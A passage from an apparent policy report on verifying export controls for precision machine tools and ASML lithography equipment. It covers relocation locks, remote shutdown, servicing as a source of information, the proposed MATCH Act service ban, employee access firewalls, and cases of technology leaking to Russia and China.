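Tsugami, a Japanese maker of precision lathes, is the clearest recent example. A METI investigation found that more than 300 of its machines had gone missing after their sale to seven Chinese companies, according to Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's sanctions commissioner. Investigators had traced about 30 to Russia. *Japan says Russian military obtained banned machine tools via Chinese firms* (Prots, 2025) reports that METI ordered Tsugami to drop the intermediaries and stop supporting its machines in Russia, because Tsugami could not disable them remotely. It is not publicly known whether the machines had relocation locks.

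Trade records suggest that most of the machines were unused when they went to Russia. *Yen don't stink* (Zayakin, 2025) reports that Russian imports of Tsugami machines and parts rose from $2.5 million in 2021 to $62 million in 2024, and that only four of the 206 shipments in 2024 were labelled "used". METI's 2010 standard deals with moves away from the place of first installation, so it leaves out new machines that have not yet been installed. DMG MORI's procedure would cover them, because each machine stays locked until an employee confirms the site.

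The country of manufacture matters too, because METI's notices cover exports from Japan and may not cover a lathe that Tsugami builds and sells in China. In *“Lost” Machines* (2025), the Ukrainian research group StateWatch describes how its journalists posed as Russian buyers and approached a Chinese dealer. The dealer declined to supply Japanese-made Tsugami lathes but offered any model from Tsugami's Chinese subsidiary, without asking for information about the buyer. DMG MORI says it has begun to apply its Japanese screening procedures to machines made in China, India, Europe and the United States.

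Even so, DMG MORI said in 2024 that it could not rule out that third parties had illegally delivered its machines or parts to Russia. It was still extending its use of locks at the time, so some machines presumably left its factories without one.

Machines can also reach a forbidden user through an apparently ordinary sale. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei studied more than 900 procurement documents that China's main nuclear weapons laboratory had published since 2022, and found that the laboratory had bought many Western machine tools. Nikkei also identified a man shown operating an advanced Japanese machine in state media footage as a laboratory employee. Its report, *Western machine tools evade sanctions to fuel China’s nuclear program*, notes that the trades appeared to be legal for the Western companies. DMG MORI was among the makers whose products may have reached the laboratory, according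 to Table.Media's *German machines in China’s nuclear program* (2023). If a maker installs a machine for a seemingly acceptable buyer who is acting for a forbidden user, a relocation lock does not stop that user from operating it where it was installed.

A relocation lock reacts to movement, so it also can't detect when war and sanctions change the status of the plant where a machine is already installed, as they did in Russia. Ukrainian military intelligence identified 1,400 Western machine tools at 160 Russian weapons plants, and about 80% of them had probably arrived before the full-scale invasion of 2022 (StateWatch, *From DMG Mori to Kalashnikov*, 2025).

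Controllers, the computers that guide machine tools, are even harder to track. Steblivskyi and Liemienov found in *Siemens and Fanuc Left Russia* that Chinese companies build German and Japanese controllers into their own machines, some of which end up in Russia. Siemens told them that it cannot always rule this out. A lock on a finished Japanese lathe does not restrict a controller sold separately. A lock can also fail, and someone with enough skill and time can defeat it.

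### Who could switch an EUV machine off

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing two anonymous sources, that ASML had assured officials it could disable its EUV machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan. Later accounts disagree about which government received the assurance. Evertiq's *ASML* names the Dutch government, while heise online's *In case China invades Taiwan* names the US government. TSMC, which owns most of the machines, can reportedly shut them down as well.

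When The Register, a technology news site, asked ASML about a "kill switch", the company declined to comment and confirmed only that its equipment needs a lot of maintenance. Gerhardt's slides show that ASML has a channel for sending authorised commands, but they do not list shutdown as one of those commands.

"Disable" could mean that ASML sends a command that stops the machine at once, withholds software the machine needs, or stops supplying parts and engineers, in which case the machine would run until something failed. Andrew Buss, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told The Register that the machines would not run for long without constant attention. If ASML meant this dependence on servicing, its assurance was true of EUV machines but had little to do with a remote off switch.

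It is also unclear who would decide whether to shut the machines down. ASML has the technical knowledge, TSMC owns the machines, and the Dutch and American governments both have legal power over parts of ASML's business. No public agreement establishes which of them could give the order, or whether TSMC could refuse. In its *Statement relating to recent book publication* (November 2025), ASML rejected as factually incorrect any suggestion that it had offered to act on behalf of a government. The statement responds to a book about the company and does not discuss remote shutdown. It and Bloomberg's report could both be true if ASML told officials what it could do without promising to do it for them.

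Stopping a machine and locating it are separate abilities. A relocation lock can disable a lathe even if its maker never finds it. Conversely, investigators traced about 30 Tsugami machines to Russia, but Tsugami could not stop them. A remote command needs a working connection, which a smuggler would have cut before moving the machine. The reported ability to disable EUV machines remotely is therefore better suited to an invasion of Taiwan, where the machines would start out connected and at known addresses, than to a machine that has disappeared. Engineers could also still take a disabled EUV machine apart to study it.

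The ability to shut machines down remotely may even make them harder to monitor. A fab that accepts a connection for maintenance may reconsider if a foreign government could use the same connection to halt production. Chinese fabs with DUV machines have the most to fear, and ASML needs their cooperation to receive any signal from those machines.

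## What servicing reveals and what a service ban would remove

A Chinese fab that blocks ASML's data link may still need ASML's engineers, so service visits are probably the company's best source of information about its DUV machines in China after delivery. The MATCH Act, the American bill that the Dutch government rejected in November 2026, would end most of those visits. Its supporters expect the machines to deteriorate without the visits. ASML would also stop seeing the machines, and governments would lose whatever they could have learned through the company.

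### What engineers do and what they learn

ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at fabs to carry out preventive maintenance, calibrate machines and swap parts, according to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* in the newsletter ChinaTalk. ASML's China president, Shen Bo, said in TMTPost's *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023) that customers often call for help at two or three in the morning. ASML expected to have more than 1,600 employees in mainland China by the end of 2023, up from about 500 in early 2018. It planned to recruit more repair and service staff, Fan reported in *ASML China to Focus on Maintenance, Service, President Says* (2023).

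Each kind of work gives an engineer a different view of the machine.

| Work on a DUV machine | What the engineer can learn | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | Serial number, model, position in the fab and start date | Whether the machine will stay there |
| Calibration | How precisely the machine lines up one exposure with the next | Why the fab wants that precision |
| Replacing lasers and other parts | Wear, and so roughly how heavily the fab uses the machine | What the machine prints |
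| Software and hardware upgrades | The machine's exact configuration | Changes that other repairers made |
| Help with the production process | Which layers and settings cause trouble | Who will buy the chips |

Helping customers with their processes comes closest to showing what a fab is making. Shen told TMTPost that ASML's service includes helping customers get the most from their machines and optimise their processes, as well as repair. An engineer who spends a week reducing the error between repeated exposures of one layer has good reason to suspect multi-patterning, though not proof of it. No shipping record could raise that suspicion.

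A fab can limit what the toolmaker's engineers see by calling them only to machines it is willing to show and using its own staff for sensitive process work. An engineer who visits one machine every week may learn nothing about another in the next building.

Most of the engineers are Chinese and work for ASML's local offices, according to ChinaTalk, although some specialists come from the Netherlands. Toolmakers commonly use subcontractors, which in China would be Chinese companies. An engineer who notices something suspicious may therefore have to report a neighbour, a former classmate or a possible future employer. The report would have to pass through the toolmaker's management, which does not want to lose the customer, before reaching a government.

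### What the supplier can pass on

Toolmakers do not publish their service contracts with Chinese fabs, so outsiders cannot tell exactly what an engineer is allowed to record. To do the job and bill for it, a toolmaker has to record the machine's serial number, the fault, the parts it fitted and the hours it worked. Process settings are the customer's trade secrets, and the customer would normally expect the toolmaker to keep them confidential.

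Despite confidentiality, the US House Select Committee on the CCP obtained enough data from ASML to calculate China's share of the company's unit sales for each type of DUV machine. The data showed what customers had bought, but the committee did not publish any account of what service engineers had seen in the fabs.

In 2023 and 2024 ASML applied for American licences to send items to SwaySure and SiEn (Qingdao), which the committee counts among Huawei's leading chipmakers. The applications also named ASML's repair subsidiaries in China as recipients. BIS had approved none of the applications when the committee reviewed them, but they showed that ASML wanted to support equipment at those two companies. A licensing authority could also ask for the machine's serial number and the site and purpose of each repair, and make a written report of the visit a condition of approval.

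China has ways to resist such a condition. Its 2021 Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. A fab that believed ASML's engineers were reporting to Washington could also escort them directly to and from the broken machine. ASML has reason to avoid a reputation for such reporting, which may help explain why it firmly rejected the suggestion that it had offered to act for a government.

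### How many DUV machines are in China

The figure of about 1,400 DUV machines in China comes from a misreading of what Shen told TMTPost in November 2023. Shen said ASML would have installed nearly 1,400 "lithography and metrology machines" in China by the end of that year. Metrology machines measure the patterns that lithography machines print. The total also appears to count everything ASML had installed since its first delivery in 1988, so it may include machines that Chinese fabs have since scrapped.

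ASML gave no breakdown. In a comment under Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025*, an editor guessed that fewer than 600 of the 1,400 were lithography machines. IO+ wrote in November 2026, without giving a source, that over 300 ASML systems operate in China.

IO+'s figure of 300 looks too low to cover lithography machines of all types. According to the House committee, China took 59% of the lithography machines ASML sold in 2024. ASML sold 418 that year, so China bought about 245 in that year alone. IO+'s figure might be closer to the number of immersion machines. China's share of ASML's immersion unit sales rose especially fast, from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024.

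No firm public count of DUV machines in China exists. The available figures support an estimate of several hundred at the end of 2023 and considerably more now. ASML sold 279 DUV machines worldwide in 2025, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026), and some of those went to China. ASML could publish the number in China by model, which a government would want to know before deciding on a service ban.

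### Permitted machines and unwanted chips

The American government worries most about what fabs make with these machines. A fab that moves from 28-nanometre to 7-nanometre chips keeps the same immersion lithography machine, at the same registered address and with the same registered owner. It changes the masks that carry the pattern, the settings and the number of exposures, and relies on its etching and deposition machines for the remaining steps.

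Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, told Congress in *Export Control Loopholes* (2025) that this happens in practice. He said the NXT:1980i machines that Chinese companies bought for older types of chip were "either stockpiled or diverted to more advanced production lines", but did not identify particular machines. His claim fits the surge in orders that the House committee found, though the surge could also have come from fabs expanding their production of older chips.

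Company structure makes the problem harder. The memory chipmaker CXMT is on an American restricted list, but its sister company CXJD was not when the House committee wrote its report. All five toolmakers sold to CXJD. The committee says the two companies support each other's work through their common owner. A toolmaker could deliver a machine to CXJD, service it there for years and truthfully report that it had never moved, while CXMT benefited from the machine's output.

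Stockpiled machines differ from installed ones because they are not yet producing anything. The memory chipmakers CXMT and YMTC have stored enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+. The toolmaker would normally learn when a fab unpacks a machine, because the toolmaker's engineers install it.

### What the MATCH Act would do

Members of both parties introduced versions of the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* in the House and Senate in April 2026. The Senate version has four main parts.

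The bill would require a licence to send any immersion DUV machine to China, and the government would have to follow a policy of refusing those licences. At present, the Dutch government decides case by case.

The same policy of refusal would apply to servicing, which the bill defines to include installation, calibration, repair, testing, diagnosis, training and process adjustments, whether an engineer does the work in person or remotely. Remote monitoring to diagnose faults would therefore probably count as servicing.

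**Parts and software.** Software and firmware updates also count as servicing. The bill would also stop exports to any "covered facility" of almost anything that American law can reach, including foreign products with any American content. Covered facilities include Chinese-owned fabs that make advanced chips and every site belonging to SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei or Hua Hong. Read literally, the bill would stop exports of replacement lasers too, but ChinaTalk finds the wording vague on that point and expects the administration to enforce no more than the minimum.

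**Allies.** The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. American agencies could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days. If an ally still had not complied, the Commerce Department would apply the controls to that country's companies through the foreign direct product rules.

Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* emphasises the effect on the five named companies, but the text's definition of countrywide controls includes servicing, so support for immersion machines would end at nearly every Chinese-owned fab. Existing foreign-owned fabs in China would be exempt from the countrywide controls. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) has the same definition of servicing, but it would expire after five years.

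The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). Supporters later tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress aims to pass before the end of each year. Senator Ruben Gallego said the MATCH Act was too broad and might slip to 2027, as IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on 8 December. Late that day, negotiators released a defence bill that included the act, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). As of 9 December, neither chamber had held its final vote, and the negotiators may have changed the April wording.

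### The case for ending service

Supporters want to use the machines' dependence on their maker. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the bill, argues that ending service could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. Some experts told ChinaTalk that all the affected machines would stop working within a year. IO+ gives 12 to 18 months before the share of usable chips starts to fall. None of these estimates comes with a published test, and they aren't directly comparable, since a machine can keep running long after its output has become uneconomic.

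A ban on new sales would not affect the machines already in China, which produce all of the country's advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware. Current rules bar American toolmakers from servicing equipment in advanced Chinese fabs but allow ASML and Tokyo Electron to do so.

The strongest verification argument for a countrywide rule concerns front companies. Senator Pete Ricketts, who introduced the Senate bill, says that Beijing easily uses them to get around restrictions on particular companies (Senator Ricketts's office, 2026). Under a countrywide rule, an inspector would not need to work out who really owned a fab or which chips it made. A newly delivered immersion machine in any Chinese-owned fab would break the rule, much as any EUV machine in China does now. Older machines would still be harder to judge, because their owners bought most of them lawfully.

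### The Dutch and ASML's objections

The Dutch government objects mainly to American control over Dutch exports, which it calls unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely ill-advised" and said existing rules made it unnecessary, according to ABC News. Because these objections concern who decides and how, the Netherlands could hold all of them and still choose to restrict servicing under its own law.

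ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, said the bill would backfire by speeding up China's development of competing technology, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. ASML also has a large financial stake in the outcome. Dassen estimated that a full service ban would cut its revenue by 14–15% and operating income by 16–17%, according to IO+.

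China is far from being able to replace the machines. A state-backed programme aims to build around five immersion machines in 2026, according to TrendForce, compared with the roughly 245 lithography machines of all types that ASML sold to China in 2024. China was pursuing its own machines long before anyone proposed a service ban, so a ban could speed that work up only slightly.

Chinese companies can replace ASML's repair services sooner than they can replace its machines. ASML's local engineers would still be in China if the company left, and ChinaTalk expects fabs to hire them at higher salaries. Parts would be harder to replace. Beijing RSLaser might supply light sources, and unauthorised parts makers are common in the industry. Nobody has shown that such suppliers could keep several hundred immersion machines accurate enough for advanced chips, so a ban would probably reduce output,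 though it is hard to predict by how much.

### What governments would stop seeing

Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, has argued that a service ban would make ASML lose control over the machines it had sold, which is the objection that matters most for verification. He said a ban would not stop Chinese fabs from making chips, and that other companies' teams would take over immediately. His remarks come from a user-posted article on the Chinese portal 凤凰网 in November 2026, which does not name the original interview.

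The article mentions Nikon and Canon among the companies able to do the work. Both are Japanese, so the bill's 150-day demand would cover them too. If the ban worked as intended, most of the replacement engineers would work for Chinese companies, and neither the US nor the Dutch government could expect to learn anything from them.

Under a service ban, ASML's engineers would no longer read serial numbers on site, parts orders would no longer show which machines were running, and any remaining data links would probably close. Fabs short of parts would have good reason to strip some machines to keep others running, or to move machines to wherever the best repair team was. ASML's register would show where each machine was at the last visit, and would become less reliable every month.

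Diversion would also become harder to notice. At present, it is unusual for a fab to abruptly stop ordering parts for one machine, and ASML can ask why. After a ban, every affected fab would stop ordering from ASML in the same year.

But Fouquet's argument has a large gap, because information that stays inside ASML does not help a government verify anything. No public evidence shows that the company regularly tells governments what its engineers see in Chinese fabs. ASML also profits from servicing the machines, so it has an interest in describing that service as a safeguard. Unless ASML has to report what it learns, governments might give up a real restriction on China's chip production to preserve access to information that only ASML has.

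The best test of a service ban would be the Chinese fabs that lost American support. In October 2022 the United States restricted American support for advanced chip production in China, and American toolmakers withdrew staff from affected sites. Advanced production continued without that support, but ASML and Tokyo Electron stayed, so the case is a poor guide to what would happen if every toolmaker left. Apparently no public record shows whether the American companies could still account for their machines afterwards. Comparing their registers with the machines actually in one of those fabs would provide better evidence than any of the current predictions.

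Governments would still have some sources of information after a service ban. They could buy Chinese chips and examine how a fab had made them, but this would not identify the machines it used. They could also follow the trade in smuggled parts. A fab that needs a genuine Zeiss lens can order one from ASML today, but under a ban it would have to approach brokers and make payments that investigators might trace.

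A government could also permit some repairs in exchange for information. It could refuse upgrades and process help, allow basic maintenance at fabs that make older chips, and require the supplier to report each machine's serial number, location and configuration. This arrangement would keep machines running that a complete ban might stop. It would also depend on engineers noticing misuse and on ASML reporting it, so inspectors would need to check a sample of the reports.

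The House committee recommended restrictions on service contracts and, for equipment that China may still buy, routine inspections by toolmakers. Immersion machines already in China would get neither service nor inspections. One easy remedy would be a final inventory. ASML's engineers could use the 150 days before a ban to record the location and configuration of every immersion machine they still service, and give the list to the Dutch government. Neither of the April bills requires this.

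## Firewalls that keep employees away from controlled technology

A complete inventory of ASML's machines would not cover the knowledge of the people who build and repair them. ASML says it keeps its employees in China away from EUV technology, documents and training, although many of them need detailed knowledge of its DUV machines. Companies also restrict access to protect trade secrets, but export law requires some of the restrictions, and American and Dutch law differ on who may see which technology.

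### When showing someone a drawing counts as an export

American export rules cover information as well as machines. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, a company makes a deemed export when it releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. "Technology" means the information needed to develop, make or use a product, such as drawings and specifications. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, guidance from an American national laboratory, lists ways to release it, including letting someone read plans, sharing it in conversation and giving hands-on training.

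If a toolmaker in California shows a controlled drawing of an EUV light source to an engineer on its staff who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, American law treats this as an export to China, even if no file leaves the building. The company needs a licence before it shows the engineer the drawing. It would not need one if the engineer were a US citizen, a permanent resident (green card holder) or a "protected individual", a group that includes refugees, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*.

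The country that matters is the one where the person most recently gained citizenship or permanent residence, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. An engineer who was born in China and later became Canadian therefore counts as Canadian.

A deemed re-export is the same kind of release in a foreign country, to someone from a different foreign country. If a Chinese engineer at ASML's headquarters in Veldhoven reads a drawing subject to American rules, the rules treat this as a re-export from the Netherlands to China. Part 734 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations also lists releases abroad that do not count as deemed re-exports, so foreign employers need fewer licences. A drawing that Dutch engineers produced without American technology may fall outside these rules.

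Dutch and EU law mainly controls where information goes. Under the EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, a company exports controlled technology if it emails the technology out of the EU or lets someone outside the EU open it on a server. Reading it out over the telephone can also count as an export, but showing it to a Chinese colleague in Veldhoven does not. The regulation also covers technical assistance, such as training and repair advice, but requires a licence for it only where certain weapons or military uses are involved. Sanctions can go further, and those on Russia ban technical assistance connected with a long list of goods.

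The table follows one drawing that both American and Dutch law control.

| Who receives the drawing | American rules | Dutch and EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese citizen on a work visa in California | Deemed export to China | Do not apply |
| A Chinese citizen with a green card in California | No licence needed | Do not apply |
| A Chinese citizen in the Netherlands | Deemed re-export to China, unless an exclusion applies | No export |
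| A Dutch citizen in Shanghai, by email from the Netherlands | Re-export to China | Export to China |

The American approach requires a company to know the nationality of everyone who might see a file. The Dutch approach is simpler to follow, but it lets an engineer lawfully spend ten years in Veldhoven learning how EUV machines work and then move to Shenzhen with that knowledge, though without any documents.

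American rules once tried to control that engineer's knowledge directly. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) counted applying "personal knowledge or technical experience acquired in the United States" abroad as a release. BIS has since replaced that definition, but a person who passes on controlled technology abroad can still break the export rules. The old definition was very hard to enforce because an inspector would have had to show what an engineer knew and where they had learned it.

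### What Americans may do for Chinese fabs

In October 2022 BIS also began requiring "US persons" to get a licence before supporting the production of advanced chips at fabs in China, wherever the equipment came from. A US person is an American citizen, permanent resident or protected individual anywhere in the world, anyone in the United States, or a company organised under American law. Support included shipping items to the fab, arranging for someone else to ship them, and servicing them. The rule covered logic chips of roughly the 14- to 16-nanometre generation and below, and advanced memory chips.

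This rule applied to equipment that was otherwise outside American control. An American ASML engineer would need a licence to repair a Dutch machine at a Chinese fab, while a Dutch colleague with the same training would not. ASML told its American staff that month to stop supporting all customers in China while it studied the rule.

BIS eased the restriction a year later for individual Americans who work for companies based in the United States or in certain allied countries, including the Netherlands. The exemption covers only individuals, so companies organised under American law, such as ASML's American subsidiaries, must still comply. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* still lists limits on support by US persons among the measures that have restricted its business in China.

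Compliance with the US-persons rule is fairly easy to check for work done on site. The service report identifies the engineer, the personnel file gives their citizenship, and the fab should have its own record of visitors. Advice by telephone is harder to check, because an American specialist who talks a Chinese colleague through a repair may appear in neither the service report nor the fab's visitor log.

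### Building an access firewall

Toolmakers do not publish the designs of their access firewalls, but the parts a firewall needs can be inferred from the export-control rules and ordinary security practice. Each part can fail differently.

The company must first classify every drawing, manual and software package by whether it is controlled, under which country's law, and for which destinations. A drawing of a mirror needs protection, unlike one of an ordinary bolt. If someone labels a controlled file as harmless, it will pass through every later barrier. Labels also get lost when people copy information, for example when an engineer pastes a critical dimension into a presentation. ASML says it relies on its own employees and those of its suppliers and partners to classify sensitive data responsibly.

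The company then has to sort its staff by citizenship, residence status, place of work and role to comply with both American and Dutch law. Legal permission alone should not be enough to open a file, because most employees have no reason to see most controlled documents. ASML says it provides access on a need-to-know basis. A DUV repair engineer in Shanghai would have neither legal permission to see an EUV manual nor a need for it. A Chinese citizen on an EUV project in Veldhoven has a reason to see the manual but may need an American licence for some of its contents. ASML reports that US licences for foreign nationals to work with controlled American items have become much harder to get in recent years.

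The company's computer systems have to enforce these decisions. The company can keep EUV documents in a separate repository and give accounts only to approved staff, so that other employees cannot open the files or find them in a search. IT administrators are a common weak point because they may be able to open everything in a system they maintain, and they often work for an outside contractor in another country. Training also needs restrictions, because an instructor can release technology without handing over a document. A toolmaker that wants to keep its Chinese staff away from EUV has to keep them out of EUV courses and check general courses for EUV material.

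Physical access matters as well. An engineer without an EUV account could still learn something by walking past a half-assembled machine in a cleanroom. Badge readers, visitor escorts and phone bans reduce this risk. Short visits are probably less dangerous than months of working in the next room and eating lunch with the EUV team.

An access log records which account opened, copied or printed a file, and when. It prevents misuse only if someone acts on it, so security staff usually set alerts for unusual behaviour, such as large downloads or opening files unrelated to the person's project. Managers also need to review access lists regularly, since people who change roles tend to keep their old permissions. An outside auditor could test the system by asking ASML to create an account with the same rights as a repair engineer in Shanghai, then using that account to search for EUV documents.

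When an employee resigns, the company can close their accounts, collect their laptop, check what they downloaded in the months before, and remind them in writing of their duty of confidentiality. These steps may come too late, because an employee who plans to take documents to a competitor can copy them long before giving notice.

ASML says in its annual report that third parties have carried out penetration tests and red-teaming, in which hired specialists try to break in. These exercises are better evidence than a written policy, but ASML does not publish the results. It also says that, as far as it is aware, no incident had a material impact in 2025. A leak that mattered a great deal for export control might not be material to a company with €32.7 billion in sales. ASML also warns investors that it may be unaware of some incidents or of their full impact.

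### Nationality and discrimination law

Employers in the United States often cannot legally hire only citizens, though that would be the easiest way to prevent deemed exports. The Immigration and Nationality Act bars most employers from rejecting refugees, asylum holders and many permanent residents for not being citizens, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. Export rules seldom require this, because BIS exempts largely the same people from the deemed-export rule.

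Companies risk discrimination claims when they ask workers for more than the export rules require. In April 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle such claims by the US Justice Department. The department had found that the company combined its export-control check with its check on the right to work, and required permanent residents to produce an unexpired foreign passport before it would employ them. A green card would have been enough for export purposes. The department advises employers to keep the two checks separate and to ask about citizenship for export purposes only as far as the job requires.

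The conflict is sharper in the Netherlands, where equal-treatment law forbids employers to discriminate by nationality and an American regulation does not automatically justify doing so. In December 2012, the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that the government had unlawfully discriminated by barring Iranians from certain nuclear courses and facilities, even though the ban was meant to carry out a UN sanctions resolution.

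A Dutch employer therefore faces less legal risk if it restricts access by place of work and role. ASML's statement about its staff in China likewise depends on where people work rather than on their nationality. The statement could be true even if Chinese engineers in Veldhoven worked on EUV machines every day, with permission and without breaking Dutch law.

### The theft from ASML in China

ASML disclosed in 2023 that a former employee in China had stolen data about its proprietary technology. The company told the authorities, began an internal review and warned that the theft might have broken export rules, according to the South China Morning Post's *Dutch chip equipment maker ASML says ex-employee in China stole proprietary tech*. The Dutch newspaper NRC later reported that the person had gone to work for Huawei.

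ASML did not say publicly which machines the data concerned, so the case does not show whether the EUV firewall failed. The employee may have been allowed to open DUV documents for work and then copied them without permission, in which case the access rules worked as designed but did not prevent the theft. The case does show that ASML's staff in China could reach information sensitive enough to raise an export-control problem. ASML also reported at least one embarrassing incident to the authorities, which makes its other statements more credible, though outsiders cannot tell how many incidents it missed.

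### The engineer who sent files to Russia

German Aksenov, a Russian engineer, worked in the Dutch chip industry from 2015 to 2024, including at ASML and the chipmaker NXP. In July 2025 a Rotterdam court sentenced him to three years in prison, according to The Moscow Times' *Dutch Court Sentences Russian to 3 Years for Sharing Microchip Technology* (2025). It convicted him of computer intrusion and of illegally providing technical assistance to Russia (Reuters' *Former ASML employee gets jail sentence for leaking tech files* (2025)).

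NV's *Prison time for Dutch man who leaked semiconductor designs to Russia* (2025) reports, citing the court, that Aksenov used his access to employers' networks for more than four years to download files he did not need for his job. An access firewall should catch this, because each download can leave a record and a reviewer could have compared the files with his duties. No public account explains why the downloads went on for so long. Perhaps nobody looked, or perhaps the files seemed close enough to his work to look normal. Any alert system would have trouble flagging such downloads in a company where many engineers are curious about work beyond their own.

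He passed files to a person in Russia through Google Drive and Telegram between January 2023 and August 2024, according to Duane Morris' *Netherlands* (2025). The information concerned how to set up a chip production line in Russia, Euronews (2025) reports. Dutch intelligence linked his contact to Russia's foreign intelligence service, according to the Dutch technology site Computable, but prosecutors referred to the domestic security service, the FSB, according to The Moscow Times. The court acquitted him of taking similar files to Russia on USB sticks, which may leave no record after the files are copied, whereas online transfers tend to leave records with the service provider.

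The prosecution also illustrates the Dutch approach. Nobody accused ASML or NXP of exporting technology by employing a Russian engineer and letting him read documents. He committed the offence of technical assistance by sharing files meant for someone in Russia. Prosecutors used sanctions law, although a lawyer told WorldECR (2025), a trade publication, that they could have used export controls instead. The case might have been harder to bring if he had shared the same files with someone in a country without such sanctions.

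### The prototype in Shenzhen

The most serious reported leak may have involved very few files. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reports that former ASML engineers built a prototype EUV machine in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen, completing it in early 2025. The machine already generates EUV light. The government is aiming for working chips in 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

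Most of this comes from two anonymous people with knowledge of the project, and Chinese authorities did not comment. Documents support some of the details. Reuters reviewed Chinese policy papers offering foreign-based chip experts signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000, and found that a team under Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology, had filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. The patents show that a former senior ASML specialist now works on the same problem in China, but they do not prove that Lin's team used ASML's secrets.

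The project recruited recently retired, Chinese-born engineers in particular, because they have sensitive knowledge and fewer professional ties to protect. One veteran engineer received an identity card in a false name and then recognised former ASML colleagues who were also using aliases. Sources also told Reuters that some naturalised citizens of other countries received Chinese passports while keeping their other nationality. An employer that sorts staff by citizenship would have no record of the new passport unless the employee declared it.

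The sources said that reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without the veterans' knowledge. The project also needs parts, which it salvages from older ASML machines or buys second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hide the final buyer. About 100 recent graduates take apart components from EUV and DUV machines and reassemble them while a camera films each desk. This work creates new technical records in China that ASML cannot restrict or monitor.

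The project's prototype lags behind ASML's machines largely because the researchers have struggled to obtain anything like Zeiss's mirrors. An engineer who remembers what a mirror has to do may still be unable to make one, so restrictions on parts remain useful even after engineers have taken their knowledge elsewhere.

ASML told Reuters that confidentiality agreements bind its former employees, that it has successfully taken legal action over stolen trade secrets, and that only select employees can access EUV knowledge. All of this may be true, and it does not contradict the Reuters report. If the veterans were among those select employees, they were allowed through the firewall because their jobs required it.

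The threat of legal action has limited force against former employees. In 2019, ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets. The engineer declared bankruptcy but is still in business in Beijing with Chinese state backing, according to court documents cited by Reuters. Reuters could not determine whether ASML had sued anyone involved in the Shenzhen project. European privacy law also limits how far the company can track people after they leave, and it may not learn that a retired engineer has moved to Shenzhen under a false name.

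A China watcher cited in Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) called the prototype a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities, but it is less clear which rule they failed to enforce. An engineer who learned about EUV lawfully, retired and moved to China may not have needed a Dutch export licence if they took no documents and did not go on advising from within the EU. The Dutch defence ministry told Reuters that the country is developing rules to make "knowledge institutions" screen personnel. Screening at universities and research institutes might keep some people out, but it would not change what experienced ASML engineers already know.

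### What an access log can prove

ASML could support its claim about its staff in China with its logs. It would list every account that had opened an EUV document over the past five years, match the accounts with personnel records, and show that none belonged to an employee working in China at the time. It would also have to check travel and network records, because an employee from Veldhoven can open a file while visiting Shanghai.

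An outside auditor would first have to check that the list of EUV documents was complete, because nobody would search the log for a file that ASML had failed to classify as EUV technology. To avoid relying on that list, the auditor could choose some EUV parts from Zeiss's delivery papers and ask who had opened the corresponding ASML drawings. The auditor would also need evidence that administrators could not edit the logs and that employees did not share accounts. With those checks, the logs would be strong evidence of which accounts had opened which files. Attendance lists for training courses could support a similar check, though they would be less reliable for informal teaching on the job.

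Logs can also help investigators after a suspected leak. If a former employee's name appeared on a Chinese patent, ASML could compare the patent with the documents that person had opened. A close match would justify further investigation and might help in court. It would not prove a leak, because an expert can reach a similar design independently, particularly when the underlying physics is published.

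An access log can show that an engineer opened a drawing 40 times, but not whether they photographed the screen, explained the drawing to a friend or could redraw it from memory ten years later. The people most useful to a rival project are usually those with the best reasons to open the files, so their records look normal.

ASML's logs also cover only its own systems. Zeiss and Trumpf keep their designs on their own servers, and many of ASML's other suppliers have drawings of the parts they make. Chipmakers such as TSMC employ engineers who work with EUV machines every day and learn how they behave, what breaks and how to fix it. A recruiter in Shenzhen could approach people at any of these companies. An inspector would need access logs from dozens of companies in several countries to cover those routes, and the logs still wouldn't show what former employees remember.

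## The 2026 allegation that an EUV machine had reached China

In June 2026 ASML had to defend its register in public. Bloomberg reported on 19 June that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, suspected that an EUV machine had reached China. Lutnick had raised this with ASML's senior executives in several meetings that spring. His department enforces American export controls, so ASML could not dismiss the allegation, but the US government published no evidence for it.

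It was also unclear what Lutnick was alleging. According to Gore-Langton, Lutnick told ASML that a machine could be operating in China, while The Next Web describes a suspicion about a machine "or parts of one". ASML's records are much more useful for checking the first allegation than the second.

### How the dispute unfolded

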